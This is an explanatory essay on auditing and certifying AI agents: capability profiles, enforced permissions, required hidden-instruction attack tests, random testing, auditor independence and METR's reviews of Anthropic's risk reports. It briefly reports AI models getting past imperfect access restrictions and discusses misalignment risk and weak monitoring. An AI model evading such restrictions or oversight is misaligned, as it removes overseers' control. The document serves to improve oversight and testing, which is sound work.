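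An assessor also has to decide which systems to check. Salesforce's *Test Your Entire Solution*, a guide for companies that sell add-ons through its marketplace, counts an outside system as in scope if Salesforce data travels to or from it, or if it helps to log in people who are buying, using or getting support for the product. A vendor therefore can't leave out a server because another company runs it, but may need that company's permission to test it. For outside systems, Salesforce suggests using the product while a program records the traffic, which can reveal undocumented connections, and then attacking the recorded addresses.

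A tester who followed the supplier's data would go from the billing system to the company that runs the model, and then to the email service. The billing account would be in scope even if the form called it read-only. But the rule is designed to protect data, and an agent can do harm without moving any. A tool that restarts a server may carry no customer data, so a tester should also follow the agent's commands.

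Companies with old systems may struggle to list everything an agent can use. Hsu and colleagues think an institution that can't produce such a list on request deserves close scrutiny, however little autonomy it claims for the agent. An assessor who examines only the accounts the vendor presents may also miss others. A safer method is to start from company-wide records, such as a list of all active logins, and identify what the agent can use.

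### Blocking what the profile leaves out

A declaration is more reliable when software enforces it. If the supplier declares that its agent reads billing records, an administrator can give the agent a login that only allows it to read those records. Any feature that needs a capability left out of the declaration will then break, and the developer will soon notice. ChatGPT plugins worked this way, since they could perform only the operations listed in their manifests. Hsu and colleagues also describe a model that the Monetary Authority of Singapore published in July 2026, in which software checks a financial agent's identity, authority and limits before each action.

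Developers could respond by declaring everything, as some Android developers did with privacy labels. A capability profile discourages this because each extra declaration can lead to more tests. Developers then have reason to declare neither too little nor too much.

If an agent operates a computer by screen and keyboard, blocking individual tools would achieve little, so the administrator has to restrict the computer's user account. Even a perfect block restricts a model's access without reducing its skill, and a model that is good at hacking may get past an imperfect block, as OpenAI's models did. A tester should therefore try some of the forbidden actions and retest the model's skill whenever the model changes.

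### A common minimum

Khoo and colleagues call the part of Singapore's ARC framework that applies to every system "minimum hygiene standards", but a low enough score can still remove any risk from it. A real minimum would be a set of tests that are required regardless of the answers on the form.

A candidate list comes from Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, which rates how well a released version of an agent is engineered, on a scale from 0 to 7 "stripes". To earn more than two stripes, an agent has to demonstrate these behaviours in actual runs, where they apply:

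- it stops at a set limit even if it can't finish its task;
- it tells the user when something has failed;
- it doesn't take consequential actions because of instructions hidden in outside text;
- it takes consequential actions only with approval or within other limits;
- it keeps any code it generates away from secrets, other files and the network.

The required tests include at least 20 hidden-instruction attacks, ten tool errors and, for agents that run code, ten hostile programs. The tester repeats each at least five times, which makes at least 200 runs for these three behaviours, and a single failure fails the agent. The 100 runs with hidden instructions would probably still miss a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs.

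The developer doesn't see the hidden-instruction attacks in advance. This is a sensible precaution, since Volkswagen's software could recognise the emissions test partly because the test was public.

The tests for consequential actions and generated code apply only to agents that do those things. Naik and colleagues judge this from the agent's code and documents. If a certifier relied on the vendor's form instead, the common minimum would depend on the declaration. Testers should therefore briefly try to make every agent run code, spend money and contact an outsider. For the supplier, the tester would send at least one email asking for a refund, even though the form doesn't mention refunds. Certifiers could add further tests for each type of agent, much as protection profiles do for firewalls.

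### Random tests outside the declared scope

A certifier can also spend part of its budget, perhaps a tenth, on tests drawn at random from those that the profile didn't call for. If one such test exposes an omission with probability *r*, then *n* independent tests expose it with probability

*1 − (1 − r)^n*

| Chance that one test exposes the omission (*r*) | 10 tests | 50 tests | 150 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
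| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 53% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Even ten tests can make it easier to deter a vendor from hiding a permission. In the earlier example, hiding the refund permission saved the vendor $60,000. If the chance of discovery rose from 1% to 18%, the penalty needed to deter the vendor would fall from $6 million to about $330,000.

Real tests are rarely independent, and this usually makes the figures in the table too high. Suppose a tester writes ten attacks in five versions each. If all five versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the 50 tests provide only as much information as ten, and with *r* at 2% the chance of discovery is 18% instead of 64%.

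The value of *r* also differs between omissions. Suppose half have an *r* of 4%, and tests can never expose the other half because the tester works on a copy of the system without the real billing account. The average *r* is still 2%, but 50 tests now find only about 43% of omissions, and no number of tests can find more than half.

A certifier can improve its chance of finding an omission in the declaration by choosing tests based on which ones it has already run. Suppose exactly one test on a list of 40 would expose the omission, and would always do so. Drawing 40 tests at random, with repeats allowed, finds the omission 64% of the time, while running each test once always finds it. A certifier should therefore avoid repeating tests until it has covered the list, and choose tests that differ as much as possible.

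Reading the billing account's settings takes minutes and would almost certainly reveal the refund permission. Random tests are more useful for things that no record shows, such as a hidden skill or a way around a restriction. But they come from an existing list, so they can't check for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

### When a profile stops being valid

The profile that Hsu and colleagues propose makes a limited claim, that an agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. It lists forbidden actions as well as permitted ones. It also has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it, which include

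- using the agent in a new setting;
- adding a more consequential kind of action;
- removing a critical control;
- giving several agents new ways to delegate work to each other;
- changing the model in a way that could alter the behaviour that someone tested.

This would catch the supplier's refund permission if an administrator added it later. Hsu and colleagues rank 12 kinds of action, mainly by how hard they are to undo, and moving money ranks far above reading records. But AIUC-1's examples of important changes don't include new permissions.

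A list of changes is useful only if somebody notices when one happens. Hsu and colleagues want software to do this. They describe a bank whose payment agent gets a new version of its model. The change matches an entry on the list, so the bank suspends the profile, and its governance committee sees the suspension the same day. But software can't react to a change that leaves no trace in the bank's records, and some tools' responses change while their version numbers stay the same.

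An expiry date limits how long such a change can go unnoticed. In the paper's two worked examples, a profile lasts at most a month. Monthly testing would take three times as many rounds as AIUC's quarterly schedule, so vendors would want to retest only the parts a change affects. Hsu and colleagues have not yet settled which changes need a full retest.

### Grading each claim by its evidence

Two identical profile entries can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how they were checked. Hsu and colleagues use three levels of checking. At Level 1 the bank compiles the profile without running any tests, at Level 2 it runs tests itself, and at Level 3 a qualified independent assessor runs them. Autonomy, setting, actions and controls each get a level, and the whole profile gets the lowest of the four. If an outside firm had tested everything about the supplier's agent except the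 human approval of emails, the overall level would still be 1.

Naik and colleagues grade evidence more finely. They give each of 40 safeguards and practices a quality rating *r* from 0 to 3, and multiply it by a credit *e* for the strength of the evidence:

*c = (r / 3) × e*

For most items, documentation earns a credit of 0.50, code 0.70, the developer's own test runs 0.85, and tests in the assessor's environment 1.00. These credits can favour a good description over a real safeguard. A top-rated safeguard that appears only in the documentation scores 0.50, while an adequate one that the assessor can see in the code scores 0.47. An agent can't earn more than two stripes without evidence from runs, which limits this effect. When developers submit their own runs, the assessor repeats a random sample where possible, and runs that fail the check count only as documentation.

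Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public agents, using only code and documents. Seventeen earned one stripe and one earned two. For the other 12, the language models that served as judges hadn't seen enough files to decide. When the judges reassessed the same evidence, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when they saw a different selection. The grade therefore depended heavily on which evidence the judges saw, which makes it risky for a certifier to let the vendor choose it. Naik and colleagues set the credits and thresholds by their own judgement and advise against using the levels as certification.

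### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Better evidence won't help much if auditors have a reason to overlook it. The strongest support for this comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories that might pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor to visit three times a year, measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the factories chose and paid their auditors, often less than the measurements cost.

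In Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories. They chose about half at random for a reform with four parts:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with an average of 24,000 that the other factories reported paying;
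- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the legal standard. Many of these false readings were just below the limit. The reform cut the rate of false reports by 80%, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once also reported more truthfully at factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

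About six months after the last audits, pollution at the reformed factories was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The researchers introduced all parts of the reform together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Random assignment without adequate pay might have produced more unfinished audits, and repeat measurements might have achieved little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor.

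AI certification resembles the old arrangement in that vendors choose their own auditors under AIUC-1. A certifier could instead assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, and everyone knew which pollutants mattered. If a second AI tester repeated the tests the first chose from the vendor's profile, both might get the same results and still miss the refunds. The second tester would have to rebuild the profile from evidence. If that cost $10,000 and the certifier did it for one system in five, it would add $2,000 to the average cost of a certificate.

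### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside experts have begun to check some AI developers' accounts of their own risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026 about its models as of mid-July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. It also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for the contractor chats, which took place over eleven months. Throughout that time, Anthropic could have truthfully answered yes on a form that asked only whether it had such filters.

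*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, examined the misalignment rating using Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

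A reader of the public report would therefore have trusted a safeguard too much, even if every sentence in the report was true. A low rating that depends on models' limited skill also needs rechecking with each more skilled model.

The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report, a fuller account that Anthropic had still written itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers report that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

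METR has since gained more access. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team in October, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

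Giving METR more access doesn't always give the public more information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered, but readers have to trust its reading of evidence they can't see.

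*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Even so, its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can't make Anthropic act on criticism or keep giving it access. Illinois's annual audits, which start in 2028, will at least be compulsory.

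### Cost, confidentiality and scarce assessors

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the practical obstacles to outside checks, including cost. It cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria in which certification took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the expense. A small AI vendor whose product changes every month could hardly wait that long.

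The best reply is to concentrate spending on the riskiest agents. Software can compare an agent's declared permissions with its actual ones fairly cheaply, so a certifier could do this for every system and save independent testing for agents that can move money or reach sensitive data. The certifier should identify those agents by their actual permissions, since a vendor could otherwise avoid the expensive tests by leaving a payment tool off its declaration. Hsu and colleagues expect their first two levels to be inexpensive, but they plan to measure the cost and would reconsider if they were wrong.

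Companies also hesitate to show outsiders how their systems work, and the department mentions commercial secrets, pressure to deliver products, and ignorance of the risks as reasons. Companies that don't know what an assessor needs may also fear revealing too much and making their systems less secure. One technical solution is a *secure enclave*, a protected environment in which an assessor can examine a system without taking away confidential information. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined have piloted enclaves for AI evaluation. The department also suggests guidelines on what companies should share. A short standard list covering account permissions, network rules and a sample of logs would be enough to check much of an agent's access without revealing the model's training methods.

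The shortage of assessors may last longer. The department estimates that the UK's AI assurance industry employs about 12,500 people, but firms say they struggle to find staff who combine technical, legal and governance skills. They mostly train auditors themselves. The government planned to help develop a recognised profession and to put £11 million into new assurance methods. It thought the market was too immature to benefit fully from accrediting assurance firms, so buyers would have little help for now in telling a good assessor from a bad one.

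Somewhat encouragingly, more auditors applied to join the Gujarat experiment than it needed, probably because it paid well. But those auditors were already certified and knew how to measure pollution. Higher fees can't immediately produce people who know how to find an AI agent's undeclared permissions. Until there are more of them, certifiers would do best to use software to compare the account settings and have people question the supplier's billing team, who may be the only ones who know what the agent's login can do.
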